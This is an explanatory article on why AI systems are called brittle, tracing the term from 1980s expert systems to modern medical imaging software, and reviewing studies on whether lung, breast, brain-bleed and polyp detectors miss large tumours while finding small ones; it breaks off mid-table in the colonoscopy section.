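# Why AI systems can detect tiny details and still miss large, obvious cases

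## What does it mean to call an AI system brittle?

Engineers call an AI system brittle when its performance falls sharply on cases outside the conditions that developers built or trained it for. Such a system can find very small features reliably and still miss a case that is obvious, meaning that any competent person would recognise it at once. Software that reads chest scans, for example, can mark a spot 5 mm across in a lung and miss a tumour many times larger. Weikert, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2019) tested one detector in *Evaluation of an AI-Powered Lung Nodule Algorithm for Detection and 3D Segmentation*. It found 75 of 83 tumours in the earliest of four stages and 7 of 80 in the most advanced. Such tumours are obvious by a human standard, not because of anything in the image itself.

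### From materials to expert systems

The word comes from the study of materials. Glass keeps its shape under load and then snaps, while copper bends first. Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh carried the comparison over to engineered systems in *Brittle System Analysis*. Hardness, in their scheme, is how well a system performs while conditions stay within its tolerance. Ductility is how well it performs once they do not. Brittleness is the first divided by the second. They also wrote down what a system is worth to its user:

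utility = P(within tolerance) × hardness × value of normal operation + P(outside tolerance) × ductility × value of operation outside it

A brittle system can still be the sensible choice, depending on how often cases fall outside its range and how much missing them matters. Suppose hypothetical detector A finds 90% of the cases within its range and 10% of those outside it, so its brittleness, the ratio of the two rates, is 9. Detector B finds 60% and 50%, for a brittleness of 1.2. If every case matters equally, A is the better choice as long as fewer than about 43% of cases fall outside the range. If a case outside the range matters ten times as much as one inside, this threshold drops to about 7%.

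AI researchers were already using "brittle" in the 1980s to describe expert systems, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge, usually as if-then rules. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) called these programs brittle because they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had planned and usually did not recognise their own limits. Its example was MYCIN, which advised doctors on blood infections and meningitis. MYCIN scored on a par with experts in bacterial disease, but its rules covered bacteria, symptoms and antibiotics and did not include death. Given a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestine, it recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died long before then.

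When a user typed in a bacterium missing from MYCIN's lists, the system displayed "unrecognized response", so the user could see the failure. A tumour detector that misses a mass usually gives no such signal, because its output is blank, just as it is for a healthy lung.

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, described brittleness as failure on problems that a program's builders had not foreseen, and proposed to fix it with an enormous store of everyday knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, gave the description that best fits the modern cases. They wrote that expert systems operate on a high plateau of competence and drop steeply when they reach the edge of their knowledge. People drop too, but from a broader plateau and more gently, because they have general knowledge to fall back on when their specialist knowledge runs out. An engineer with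 an unfamiliar faulty circuit can use general electronics and, if that fails, try shaking the device.

Their illustration was a hypothetical skin-disease program that might diagnose measles in "a ten year old car with reddish spots on its body". This error is the reverse of the missed tumour, since the program reports a disease where none exists.

The safety researcher David Woods applies the term "brittle" to organisations as well as software. In *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy* he defines brittleness as "a sudden collapse in performance when events challenge system boundaries", and gives the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 as an example. He calls the opposite graceful extensibility, a system's capacity to stretch when something new happens. Surfing Complexity's *dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021) explains that in organisations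 this capacity comes from people who change how the work gets done. On this view, a hospital could be less brittle than the software it buys, provided its staff notice when the software has failed.

### How a nodule detector is trained and scored

Training examples set the boundary for a modern detector, as written rules did for an expert system. For example, radiologists mark the nodules in many CT scans, which are stacks of cross-sectional X-ray images. A nodule is a rounded spot in the lung up to 30 mm across (anything larger is a mass). A neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, takes in the images and produces a score for each location. A training program compares the scores with the radiologists' marks, adjusts the values slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Nobody writes a definition of a nodule into the network. The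 network's training range is the span of sizes, shapes and settings that the examples cover.

The detector that Weikert and colleagues tested works in stages. One network outlines the lungs and their lobes. Another proposes suspicious regions and gives each a probability. The software then cuts out a small block around each candidate, and a third network scores the block to filter out false alarms. A weighted sum of this score and the earlier probability determines whether the candidate counts as a nodule. Finally, a separate procedure traces the nodule's edge. The training examples for the detection stage were no larger than 3 cm.

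Sensitivity and the number of false positives per scan summarise how well such a system does. Sensitivity is the share of true cases it detects, and a true case it misses is a false negative. False positives are marks on things that are not nodules. In *External validation of the performance of commercially available deep-learning-based lung nodule detection*, Fukumoto, Yamashita and colleagues (2025) ran a commercial product on screening scans from 43 patients, who had 100 nodules between them. The software made 396 marks, of which 96 fell on real nodules.

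- Sensitivity: 96 / 100 = 96%
- False positives per scan: (396 − 96) / 43 ≈ 7.0

About three marks in four were therefore wrong. The 96% is also slightly too high. A radiologist drew up the list of 100 nodules and added three that only the software had found, so the list omits any nodule that both of them missed.

Developers can trade false positives against missed nodules by changing the score at which a candidate becomes a mark, or by filtering the candidates harder. *Automatic detection of small lung nodules on CT utilizing a local density maximum algorithm* (2003) reports a test of an early program on eight normal scans with 266 simulated nodules added. The first stage found 251 of the nodules, along with 906 false positives per scan. A filter cut the false positives to about 5 per scan but also discarded 27 of the simulated nodules. A staged detector can thus miss a tumour by never proposing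 the region or by proposing it and then discarding it, and the finished output looks the same in both cases.

An AI system can also have a high overall sensitivity and still miss every case of a rare kind. *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists* (Watanabe, Morisaka and colleagues, 2026) compared two products with two radiologists on hospital scans of 102 patients. Only 20 of the 353 nodules and masses measured 30 mm or more. A program that missed all 20 and nothing else would have had a sensitivity of 94.3%, the same as the better radiologist. The two products scored 89.2% and 80.2%.

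### Distribution shift

These scores describe a system's performance on one collection of scans. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained on and the cases it is used on. If x is the input (the scan) and y is the correct answer, the training pairs come from one probability distribution, p_train(x, y), and the pairs in use come from another, p_use(x, y). The two distributions can differ in several ways, with different consequences.

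The inputs may change while the right answer for any given input stays the same. Manufacturers typically train nodule detectors on images of slices 1 to 1.25 mm thick, according to Watanabe and colleagues, whereas their hospital's scans used 5 mm slices. A thick slice averages more tissue into each point of the image and blurs small nodules. The same product scored 96% in the study by Fukumoto and colleagues and 89.2% at this hospital, and Watanabe and colleagues attribute part of the drop to slice thickness. The comparison is loose because the hospital's patients had more complicated disease and its list of nodules included solid ones as small as 3 mm, while the screening list covered only nodules above 4 mm.

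The classes may instead become more or less common, while each looks the same as before. Suppose a detector has 90% sensitivity and makes one false mark per scan. In 100 scans containing 100 nodules, it makes 90 correct marks and 100 false ones, so 47% of its marks are correct. In 100 scans containing 10 nodules, it makes 9 correct marks and 100 false ones, so only 8% are correct. The marks are much less reliable, but sensitivity is still 90%, so this change cannot by itself explain a missed tumour.

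A kind of case may also be absent from training, as tumours over 3 cm were for the detector in the Weikert study. This form of distribution shift matters most for large, obvious misses. When inputs have only become more or less common, developers can compensate by giving each training example a weight of p_use(x) / p_train(x), so that cases that are more common in use count for more in training. For an absent kind of case, the denominator is zero and there is no example to weight. The network still produces a score, but its scores for such cases were never checked in training. Distribution shift does not always lead to brittle behaviour, because the score may still be right. The Weikert detector found most of the second-stage tumours, which measure up to 5 cm.

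An AI system's score can fall because the definition of a right answer has changed, even if the system has not got worse. One of the products in the Watanabe study marks nodules of 2 mm and larger, but the study counted solid nodules only from 3 mm. A correct mark on a 2.5 mm solid nodule was therefore recorded as a false positive, which lowered the product's score.

Shifts like these are common in lung imaging. Li and colleagues used nine groups of patients to test eight models that estimate the cancer risk of an already detected nodule. RSNA's *lung cancer predictive models* (2025) reports that the models generalised poorly beyond the settings of their training data. Detection performance can vary as much. The CT system in *The Development of an Intelligent Agent* found 90 of 104 nodules (87%) in one dataset and 6 of 19 (32%) in another, so its pooled sensitivity of 78% is a poor guide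 to its performance on either.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

The statement that AI catches tiny details and misses the obvious combines three claims, each of which can be true or false regardless of the others.

In one form of brittleness, performance falls as cases grow past the size range the system was trained on. To test for this, researchers need a system with a known training range and enough cases on both sides of its upper limit. They also need to separate the effect of size from the effects of features that accompany it. Large lung tumours, for example, more often touch the lining of the lung, and that contact was the strongest predictor of a miss in the analysis by Weikert and colleagues. Small samples also make the effect hard to establish. *A Highly Reliable Convolutional Neural Network Based Soft Tissue Sarcoma Metastasis Detection from Chest X-ray Images* reports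 worse detection above 5 cm than between 1 and 5 cm, but this is based on only 16 large tumours.

Another claim is that performance falls on unusual cases of any size. Testing this requires comparing ordinary and unusual cases of similar size. Watanabe and colleagues come close to this with a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of one feature while holding others fixed. For one product, the odds of detecting a given nodule were about half as high (0.54 times) when the patient had ten or more nodules. For the other, the odds were 0.35 times as high when the nodule was near the centre of the chest. The figure for multiple nodules is less certain because all 138 of those nodules came from six patients, so one or two odd scans could account for much of the effect. If systems miss cases because they are unusual, and large size is only one way of being unusual, adding large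 tumours to the training set will leave most of the problem in place.

The remaining claim is that a person would not make these mistakes. Testing this requires people to read the same scans unaided, as two radiologists did in the Watanabe study. Both found a conspicuous large mass that both products missed, but they also missed a faint, hazy nodule that both products found. *Deep learning for the detection of benign and malignant pulmonary nodules* reports a similar pattern on a larger scale. Most of a panel of radiologists found all 59 primary lung cancers across two test sets, while the software missed three. In one of those sets, most of the panel missed 55 metastases, tumours that had spread from elsewhere in the body, and the software found 41 of them.

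The software in that study most often missed hazy or partly hazy nodules and nodules lying against the lung lining. A miss can therefore be peculiar to software without involving anything large. A radiologist might also overlook a tumour several centimetres across if it sits in a collapsed part of the lung, so not every large miss is peculiar to software.

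## Do medical imaging systems miss large tumours while finding small ones?

Some do, though the evidence comes almost entirely from chest imaging. In that field, at least one commercial product and one research algorithm found large tumours much less often than small ones. Another product, tested on the same scans as the first, showed no clear drop in detection of large tumours. Most published evaluations include too few large tumours to show whether a system has this problem.

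### Two products and two radiologists on the same scans

In the most useful recent test, published in June 2026, Watanabe and colleagues compared two radiologists with two products, one from Fujifilm and one from the Tokyo company Plusman. All the patients were at a Japanese university hospital and had confirmed or suspected lung cancer. Two other radiologists drew up the reference list of 353 nodules and masses, using the clinical and pathology reports and everything the first two and the software had marked. Only 20 of the 353 were masses.

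The Plusman product did markedly worse on these 20. Watanabe and colleagues express the difference as an odds ratio. The odds of detection are the number of tumours found divided by the number missed, and the odds ratio divides the odds for one group by the odds for another. The product found 283 of the 353 nodules and masses, and its odds ratio for masses, before any adjustment, was 0.27. Only one split of the 20 masses fits both figures:

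- Masses: 11 found and 9 missed, so the odds are 11 / 9 ≈ 1.22
- Smaller nodules: 272 found and 61 missed, so the odds are 272 / 61 ≈ 4.46
- Odds ratio: 1.22 / 4.46 ≈ 0.27

The product found 55% of the masses and 82% of everything smaller. After Watanabe and colleagues adjusted for other features, such as contact with the lung lining and the number of nodules in the patient, the odds ratio was 0.24 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.64). A value of 1 would mean no difference, and the whole interval lies below it. The interval is wide because there were only 20 masses.

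The Fujifilm product showed no significant effect of this kind. It missed at least one mass, and probably no more than three. This estimate is based on how the researchers chose features for their final analysis. They kept only features with a p-value below 0.20 in a first pass, and mass size did not qualify for this product. Its detection rate for masses was therefore somewhere near its overall rate of 89%. Both products read the same images, so the patients and the scanner cannot fully explain the Plusman product's result.

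Slice thickness is not a good explanation either, because a mass 30 mm across spans about six of the hospital's 5 mm slices. Fukumoto and colleagues, who tested the Fujifilm product on thinner slices, also note that 5 mm is the recommended thickness for it, so the hospital's scans followed the recommendation for at least that product.

One radiologist's odds of finding a nodule were 5.7 times as high when it was larger than 8 mm as when it was smaller than 6 mm, after adjustment for other features. This radiologist had 19 years of experience in chest imaging but must have missed at least one of the 20 masses, because the researchers could calculate an odds ratio for this reader's masses, which is impossible with a perfect score. The other radiologist, who had only five years of experience, found all 20. Even a specialist asked to look for masses can overlook one, although neither radiologist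 did so nearly as often as the Plusman product.

One reason to be careful with the result is that all the patients came from one hospital. Another is that the researchers tested about a dozen features for each reader and product, which makes it more likely that one of them will look important by chance. The p-value for masses was 0.004, so chance is not a very good explanation here, but the estimated size of the effect is based on nine missed masses. I would not be surprised by a true detection rate anywhere between a third and three-quarters.

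### An algorithm trained on nodules up to 3 cm

The drop was far steeper in the older study by Weikert and colleagues. They ran a research algorithm on scans of 320 patients at University Hospital Basel, all with lung cancer confirmed by laboratory tests on tissue. The scans were PET/CTs, which combine a CT with an image of where the body takes up a radioactive sugar, but the algorithm received only the CT.

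Doctors assign the main tumour in lung cancer a T category based on its size and what it has grown into. T1 tumours measure up to 3 cm, T2 up to 5 cm, T3 up to 7 cm and T4 more than 7 cm. A smaller tumour goes into a higher category if it has invaded certain structures, such as the chest wall or the heart. The algorithm's training examples measured no more than 3 cm, the upper limit for T1.

| Category | Tumours | Mean volume | Diameter of a sphere of that volume | Found |
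|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 83 | 3.0 cm³ | 1.8 cm | 75 (90.4%) |
| T2 | 106 | 17.8 cm³ | 3.2 cm | 75 (70.8%) |
| T3 | 51 | 56.7 cm³ | 4.8 cm | 15 (29.4%) |
| T4 | 80 | 210.0 cm³ | 7.4 cm | 7 (8.8%) |

The diameters come from the formula for the volume of a sphere, V = πd³/6. For T4, d = (6 × 210 / π)^(1/3) ≈ 7.4 cm. They are only a rough guide to the size of the tumours the algorithm missed, because real tumours are irregular and a few very large ones can raise the mean. Even when the algorithm did find a large tumour, it tended to trace only part of it and so underestimated the volume.

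Large tumours touch the pleura, the lining around the lungs, more often than small ones do. The algorithm found 94 of the 95 tumours that did not touch the pleura (98.9%), but only 78 of the 225 that did (34.7%). It may therefore have missed T4 tumours mainly because of that contact rather than their size.

The published totals allow only a partial check, but they show that contact with the lining cannot alone explain the low detection rate for T4 tumours. The algorithm found only seven of the 80 T4 tumours, and it missed only one tumour of any size that was clear of the lining, so at most eight T4 tumours can have been clear of it. Among tumours that touched the lining, the detection rate was about 50% for T1 to T3 together and below 9% for T4.

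Weikert and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a regression that included both diameter and contact. With contact held fixed, each extra millimetre of diameter lowered the odds of detection by about 5%, or 38% per centimetre. Contact lowered the odds by a factor of 74, though the confidence interval ran from 9 to 592.

The effect of size is still hard to isolate. The researchers recorded contact with the lining only as yes or no, so a tumour that just touched it counted the same as one that had grown through it into the chest wall, which large tumours are presumably more likely to do. The algorithm also did better on rounder tumours with a more even texture. Because so few T4 tumours did not touch the lining, the study offers almost no evidence about very large tumours in the middle of a lung.

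Small nodules are also harder to detect when they touch other tissue. In *Does a Deep Learning–Based Computer-Assisted Diagnosis System Outperform Conventional Double Reading*, the software found 247 of 261 nodules. Of the 14 it missed, five lay against the pleura and nine against blood vessels. Ten of the 14 measured between 1 and 3 cm.

The algorithm missed 73 of 80 T4 tumours, and it makes little difference to the patient whether size or contact was to blame. The cause matters to a developer, though, because adding more large tumours to the training set would help with size but might do nothing if, for example, the computed outline of the lung cuts off whatever touches its edge.

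### Chest X-rays from general practice

Both of these studies used patients whom doctors already knew or suspected to have cancer. In *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection*, Maiter, Hocking and colleagues (2023) studied a more ordinary population. They tested Samsung's Auto Lung Nodule Detection, then on the market, on 5,722 chest X-rays that general practitioners had requested in Sheffield, UK. Specialists diagnosed lung cancer in 92 of the patients.

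The researchers then went back over 34 cancers that the software had missed. In 12 of these cases, nothing was visible on the X-ray even in hindsight. Of the 22 visible cancers, about 64%, or 14, were masses. Only three cases involved cancerous nodules. The rest involved signs such as a collapsed part of the lung or fluid around it, and some cases had more than one sign. (The software's reported sensitivity implies 36 missed cancers, not 34. The researchers counted a marker in the wrong place as a miss, which may explain the other two.)

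In one of these X-rays, the software missed a cancer in the lower left lung and marked the patient's first rib as suspicious. In another, it marked a pacemaker and missed a cancerous nodule near the centre of the chest. Across the whole set, it raised 943 false alarms, about 70% of which involved normal anatomy.

The 64% is the share of visible misses that were masses, not the share of masses that the software missed (the miss rate). Calculating the miss rate would also require the number of masses that the software found, which Maiter and colleagues do not report. If most of the visible cancers in these patients were masses, most of the misses would be masses too, even if the software did equally well at every size.

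The study does show that a commercial product missed at least 14 masses that a radiologist could see in hindsight. The radiologists who originally reported the X-rays flagged 80% of the visible cancers, compared with 68% for the software. The researchers give no breakdown by size of the cancers the radiologists missed.

According to Maiter and colleagues, neither the training set for Samsung's software nor the sets used to test it before its release included any masses. The training set contained 17,210 X-rays from one South Korean centre, about a fifth of them with cancerous nodules and the rest normal.

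### Evaluations that cannot settle the question

Neither of two other studies from 2026 seems to report results by tumour size. Maiter also led one of them, which compared seven chest X-ray products on 5,235 X-rays. These came from the same hospital and the same months as the 2023 study, so the patients must largely overlap and the sample is not independent.

AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection* reports that the products' sensitivity for visible cancers ranged from 20.8% to 77.8%. The radiologists' reports identified a tumour in 59.7% of these cases, according to *Commercial AI varies in lung cancer detection*. These percentages are consistent with a total of 72 visible cancers, of which the weakest product would have found 15, the strongest 56 and the radiologists 43. Neither account gives separate results for nodules and masses.

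One relevant X-ray, from an 86-year-old woman, showed a classic Golden S sign, in which the edge of a collapsed upper lobe bulges around a central tumour in the shape of a reversed S. Radiologists learn this sign as a strong hint of cancer. AuntMinnie reports that three of the seven products marked nothing. Another outlined the right area but labelled it as a partial lung collapse, with no indication of cancer.

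The other study, *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026), is an audit at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. It compared one product's output with radiologists' reports on 650 consecutive CT scans. The two agreed fully on only 104 scans (16%). On 340 scans (52%) they disagreed about something that could change the patient's care, including 180 where they disagreed about whether a nodule was there.

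That figure of 180 combines nodules the software missed with false alarms, and the audit gives no miss rate by size. It includes images of two missed nodules, which measured 4 mm and 2 mm. It classes both as important enough to affect care, although its own definition generally starts at 6 mm for solid nodules. The audit provides no evidence on whether the software misses large tumours.

Kondrashova, Klimeš and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of AI software tools for automated detection, quantification and categorization*, ran two tools on scans from 946 people in a German screening trial. The tools were a commercial product from Coreline Soft and a Siemens prototype. The scans contained 3,345 nodules and masses, of which only five were masses. Each tool found three of the five masses (60%). For nodules of at least 113 mm³, or about 6 mm across, the tools found 83% and 72%.

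This fits the idea that detection gets worse above 3 cm, but finding one more mass would have raised either tool's rate to 80%. The largest mass was also only 18.9 cm³, equal to a sphere 3.3 cm across, so the trial didn't test tumours as large as those the Basel algorithm missed. Even so, one of the masses the Coreline product missed was a cancer in a 69-year-old patient.

Other evaluations leave out large tumours. The largest nodule in the screening test of the Fujifilm product was 24 mm across. *Lung nodule detection and potential impact on guideline-based management* (Jöbstl, Luger and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial tools on scans from 740 hospital patients, more than half of whom were having their cancer staged. Some of these patients probably had masses, but the radiologist reviewed only findings that the software had marked and that measured between 5 mm and 3 cm, so the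 results could not include a mass whether or not the tools found it.

The published accuracy of such a product would therefore often be the same even if the product missed every mass.

### The tumour that fills half the frame

No published case seems to match the popular story that an AI system overlooked a tumour filling half the image. Such a tumour would be nearly impossible on a chest CT. The image usually covers a square about 35 cm on each side, so the tumour would be some 28 cm across, wider than a lung. A sphere with the mean volume of the T4 tumours in Basel would cover less than 4% of the image. The story would be more plausible for a tightly cropped picture.

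The closest documented case is probably a conspicuous mass, pictured by Watanabe and colleagues, that both radiologists found and both products missed. Weikert and colleagues show a T4 tumour, grown into the chest wall, that their algorithm missed completely. Neither paper gives measurements for the tumour it shows. The first case matches the story better because it involves commercial products and radiologists who read the same scan without help.

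### Were these tools used outside their purpose?

A manufacturer could object that its nodule detector is sold to find nodules, so missing a mass is not a failure.

This is fair as a defence of the Basel algorithm. Weikert and colleagues knew about the 3 cm limit and tried the algorithm on larger tumours to find out whether it could help with staging, which nobody was selling it for. Their result is good evidence of how badly such an algorithm can do outside its training range, but it does not show that a product failed at its intended use.

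The objection is weaker for the Sheffield X-rays. General practitioners request a chest X-ray because they do not yet know what is in the patient's chest. Hospital staff cannot keep masses away from a nodule detector unless someone reads the images first, which is the work the software is supposed to speed up. Samsung's software gives a yes or no answer on whether there is a suspicious nodule. A "no" for a patient with a 5 cm mass may be correct in the manufacturer's terms, but a busy doctor could easily take it as reassurance.

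The harm would be greater if hospitals used the output to decide which images to read first, one of the uses mentioned in EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Tools Show Wide Accuracy Gap in UK Study*. A patient with a mass could then be among the last to have their image read. Samsung's software also did poorly at its stated task. When Maiter and colleagues excluded masses, the software found 54.5% of the suspicious nodules in radiologists' reports.

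The objection is weaker still for the two Japanese products. Watanabe and colleagues describe both as systems for detecting nodules and masses, though a manufacturer might dispute this because both product names refer only to nodules. The researchers ran both products on the standard clinical settings. They quote a minimum size for each from the manufacturers' instructions and mention no maximum. A radiologist who relied on the Plusman product would have had little warning that it might miss nearly half of the masses.

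The objection also doesn't account for misses of nodules well within the stated range. *Clinical application of convolutional neural network lung nodule detection software* (Mark, Papalia and colleagues, 2024) compared a Siemens product with a radiologist on 167 scans from an Australian hospital. The solid nodules that the software missed had an average diameter of 11.5 mm, a size that a nodule detector is meant to find, while those that the radiologist missed averaged 4.7 mm. Developers can also design for larger targets, as Arnaud Setio's research group did when it built a separate detector for large nodules.

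## How often are the missed cases large rather than small?

Outside lung imaging, the missed cases are usually not large. On mammograms and brain scans, most of the lesions that AI systems miss seem to be small, faint or mild. Exceptions include breast cancers 20 mm across. Many researchers do not measure what the software missed.

A count of misses can also mislead, because small lesions are usually more common than large ones. For example, most of the lesions that the Plusman lung product missed were small, even though it missed masses at a higher rate. Comparing the lesions that the software missed with those it found is more informative, but only some studies allow this.

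### Breast cancers on mammograms

In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (2025), van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues looked for cancers on which software and radiologists had disagreed. They used 1,829 mammograms (breast X-rays) from six European institutions, 421 of them with cancer. The software, made by Lunit, scores each breast from 0 to 100% by how suspicious it looks for cancer. The researchers followed the company's advice and treated any score above 10% as a call for further tests. They counted a cancer as missed by the software if it scored below 10% and at least one radiologist had flagged it.

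After exclusions, there were 15 cancers that the software had missed and 11 that it had flagged but a radiologist had missed. The software's misses had a median size of 9.0 mm and a maximum of 21 mm, compared with 21.0 mm and 64 mm for the human misses. The software was right in every disagreement over a cancer larger than 21 mm, the reverse of the pattern in the lung studies.

The human figure may not generalise, since ten of the 11 human misses came from one hospital in Padua and the researchers could not explain why. Large lesions on a mammogram are also not always obvious. Some consist of tiny specks of calcium scattered over a wide area, and radiologists who re-read the images reported suspicious calcium about twice as often in the human misses as in the software's misses. Software that is good at detecting small details could therefore do well on such lesions.

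A larger study had a similar result. Song and colleagues in Seoul ran commercial software on the mammograms of 1,082 women with 1,097 invasive cancers. According to RSNA's *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?*, the software missed 14% of the cancers, or about 154. It was more likely to miss cancers that were small, low-grade (slow-growing in appearance) or in dense tissue, which looks white on a mammogram, as tumours do. This compares the missed cancers with those the software found, so small cancers being more common can't explain the result.

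Radiologists judged 62% of these missed cases actionable, meaning roughly that the image showed enough to justify further tests. Radiologists had also missed about a third of the cases the software missed.

*Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), a systematic review by Zeng, Houssami and colleagues, includes some larger missed cancers. It covers seven studies with 447,676 examinations, but only two gave the sizes of missed cancers. Both tested Transpara, software that scores mammograms up to 10 for suspicion of cancer. In the larger study, from Norway, the 212 missed cancers were generally smaller than the 745 the software found.

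The other study, from Sweden, covered 9,581 women, 68 of whom had cancers that radiologists had found at screening. The software gave seven of these cancers a score of 5 or less, which the researchers treated as low risk. Three measured 7 mm or less, three measured 20 mm, and the size of the seventh is unknown. Six of the seven appeared as masses with spikes radiating from the edge, a classic sign of cancer, although all six were in dense breasts.

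The three 20 mm cancers are the closest these breast studies come to an obvious miss, but 20 mm is only the upper limit of the smallest size category for breast tumours. The researchers also used an older version of the software than the Norwegian team did.

The software is useful overall despite such misses. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the results of a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, so the share missed fell by about a quarter. They did this without raising more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance.

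The trial measured radiologists and software together, so a large cancer that the software missed still counted as detected if the radiologist caught it.

### Not seeing a lump and judging it harmless

A low score on an obvious lump can be correct, because mammography software estimates how likely a breast is to contain cancer, and many lumps are harmless.

*Strengths and challenges of the artificial intelligence* (Mansour, Soliman and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of Lunit's software on 6,600 mammograms of dense breasts. One patient, aged 50, had a large cyst, a sac filled with fluid, which showed up as an obvious mass. The software scored the breast "Low", meaning under 10%, and highlighted nothing. The lump was benign, so this was not the failure it could easily seem to anyone who saw only the picture and the score. The researchers found that the software generally gave single cysts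 low scores whatever their size.

Another patient had a cluster of small cysts, which the software scored at 96%. This was a false alarm, apparently because the cluster looked like one dense, irregular mass. A third patient had a cancer partly hidden by other tissue. The software scored this breast "Low" and highlighted nothing, as it had for the large cyst.

A blank image can therefore mean that the software responded to a lump and correctly scored it as harmless, responded to a cancer but scored it too low, or barely responded at all. Radiologists similarly distinguish between human readers failing to notice a lesion and noticing it but misjudging it.

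Van Winkel and colleagues think that the software in their study mostly misjudged the cancers it missed, because their scores fell below the threshold and were sometimes close to it. This evidence is weak because every miss falls below the threshold by definition, and only the scores close to it suggest that the software had responded to the cancer. Some of the cancers were hard for anyone to see. When 14 radiologists re-read the images, 29% of their ratings of the software's misses were "no visible lesion", compared with 16% for the human misses.

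Lowering the threshold will recover a cancer that the software scored slightly too low, but it will mostly add false alarms if the software did not respond to the cancer at all. Even when a lower threshold works, it can greatly increase false alarms. In Zeng and colleagues' pooled results for Transpara, between a threshold of 9 and one of 3, missed cancers fell from about 12 to 2 per 10,000 examinations, while false alarms rose from 11% of examinations to 72%.

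The two lung products in the Watanabe study were meant to mark harmless lumps too, so a lump being harmless does not excuse missing it.

### Bleeding in the brain

Software that looks for bleeding on head CT scans also seems to miss mostly minor cases, though one study complicates this. Two of the three studies here tested qER, made by the Indian company Qure.ai.

*A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) covered 1,315 scans that 44 UK hospitals had sent to a remote reporting company. The software missed 16 of the 112 scans with bleeding. Nine of the 16 were bleeds in the space around the brain, and the auditors described eight of those nine as small or tiny. They did not report any of the 16 as significant.

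This evidence is encouraging but not very strong. The auditors saw the software's output before they gave their verdicts, and four of the seven authors work for Qure.ai. The sample of 16 misses is also small. Even if 17% of all the software's misses were significant, a sample that size would contain none about one time in twenty.

In the other test of qER, *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool* (2025), Mabit, Lepoittevin and colleagues examined scans of 682 patients with head injuries at a French trauma centre. The software missed 11 of 98 bleeds. A neuroradiologist and a neurosurgeon reviewed the 11 and put ten in the mildest grade of a severity scale for head injuries and one in the next grade up. None of these patients had surgery. Two died in hospital, one of a later stroke caused by a blocked vessel and the other of a lung complication of COVID-19.

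Mabit and colleagues do not give grades for the 87 bleeds that the software found, so we can't calculate a miss rate for each grade. They do separate patients by severity of injury. The software missed 8 of 55 bleeds after minor injuries (15%) and 3 of 43 after major ones (7%). The numbers are small, but there is no sign that the software does worse on serious cases.

Kundisch, Hönning and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies*, compared software from the Israeli company Aidoc with the original radiology reports on 4,946 scans from 18 hospitals. The software missed 33 of the 267 confirmed bleeds, and the reports missed 29.

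Of the software's 33 misses, 17 measured 5 mm or more, and the largest measured 18 mm. Of the 28 human misses with a recorded size, 8 measured 5 mm or more. Ten of the software's misses involved more than one type of bleeding, compared with three of the human misses. The software's misses were therefore somewhat more substantial than the human ones. But if there were no real difference in size, a size gap at least this wide would still occur about 7% of the time.

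Kundisch and colleagues found no significant link between the size of a bleed and the software's errors. They suggest that size affects the software less than it affects people, who more easily overlook small bleeds. The data do not support the stronger claim that the software does worse as bleeds get larger.

The larger missed bleeds were not necessarily obvious. The researchers measured each bleed at its widest point, so a thin film of blood could count as 18 mm. About half of the missed bleeds lay directly under the top of the skull, where bone often causes streaks and blurring on a CT scan.

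At the main hospital, 29 patients with confirmed bleeding died, and the software had missed the bleed in three of them (10%), close to its overall miss rate of 12%. If the software missed only trivial bleeds, its miss rate would probably be lower among patients who died. But three cases are too few to be sure, and the bleeding may not have caused the deaths.

### Polyps in the bowel

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyzes the video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. Trials usually compare doctors working with and without the software, so they measure how much it helps rather than what it misses.

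The extra polyps that doctors find with AI software during colonoscopy seem to be mostly tiny. In *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (2025), Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues review an analysis of 44 randomised trials. With software, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a common type of polyp that can become cancerous, rose from 36.7% to 44.7%. The number of advanced adenomas, which are large or have other worrying features, hardly changed, at 0.16 per colonoscopy with software and 0.15 without. However, the same analysis found a 16% relative increase in the detection rate for advanced adenomas, so the results are not entirely consistent.

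Doctors already find most large polyps without help, which is a simpler explanation for this pattern than software that catches tiny details and misses large things. *A novel cloud-based artificial intelligence for real-time detection of colorectal neoplasia* (Kader, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that colonoscopy misses 26% of all adenomas but only 6% of large ones. If doctors find 94% of advanced adenomas, and this gives 0.15 per colonoscopy, perfect software could raise the figure only to 0.15 / 0.94 ≈ 0.16. The trial results would therefore be much the same whether the software could detect every large polyp or only the ones doctors would find anyway.

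Kader and colleagues also mention a more direct test of a newer detector on large, flat growths. The detector missed half of them or marked them only in part after the doctor had adjusted the camera's position or the inflation of the bowel. Spadaccini and colleagues suspect that flat and invasive growths account for many of the software's misses because developers include too few of them in the training data.

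The developers of the software that Kader and colleagues tested tried to avoid this. Polyps of 10 mm or more made up over 10% of their training examples, compared with 5 to 7% of polyps in practice. The researchers then ran a randomised trial, called EAGLE, and analysed 841 patients in four European countries. Doctors found 0.12 large polyps per colonoscopy with the software and 0.05 without it. The published percentages imply these totals:

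| | With software (417 patients) | Without software (424 patients) |
|---|---|---|
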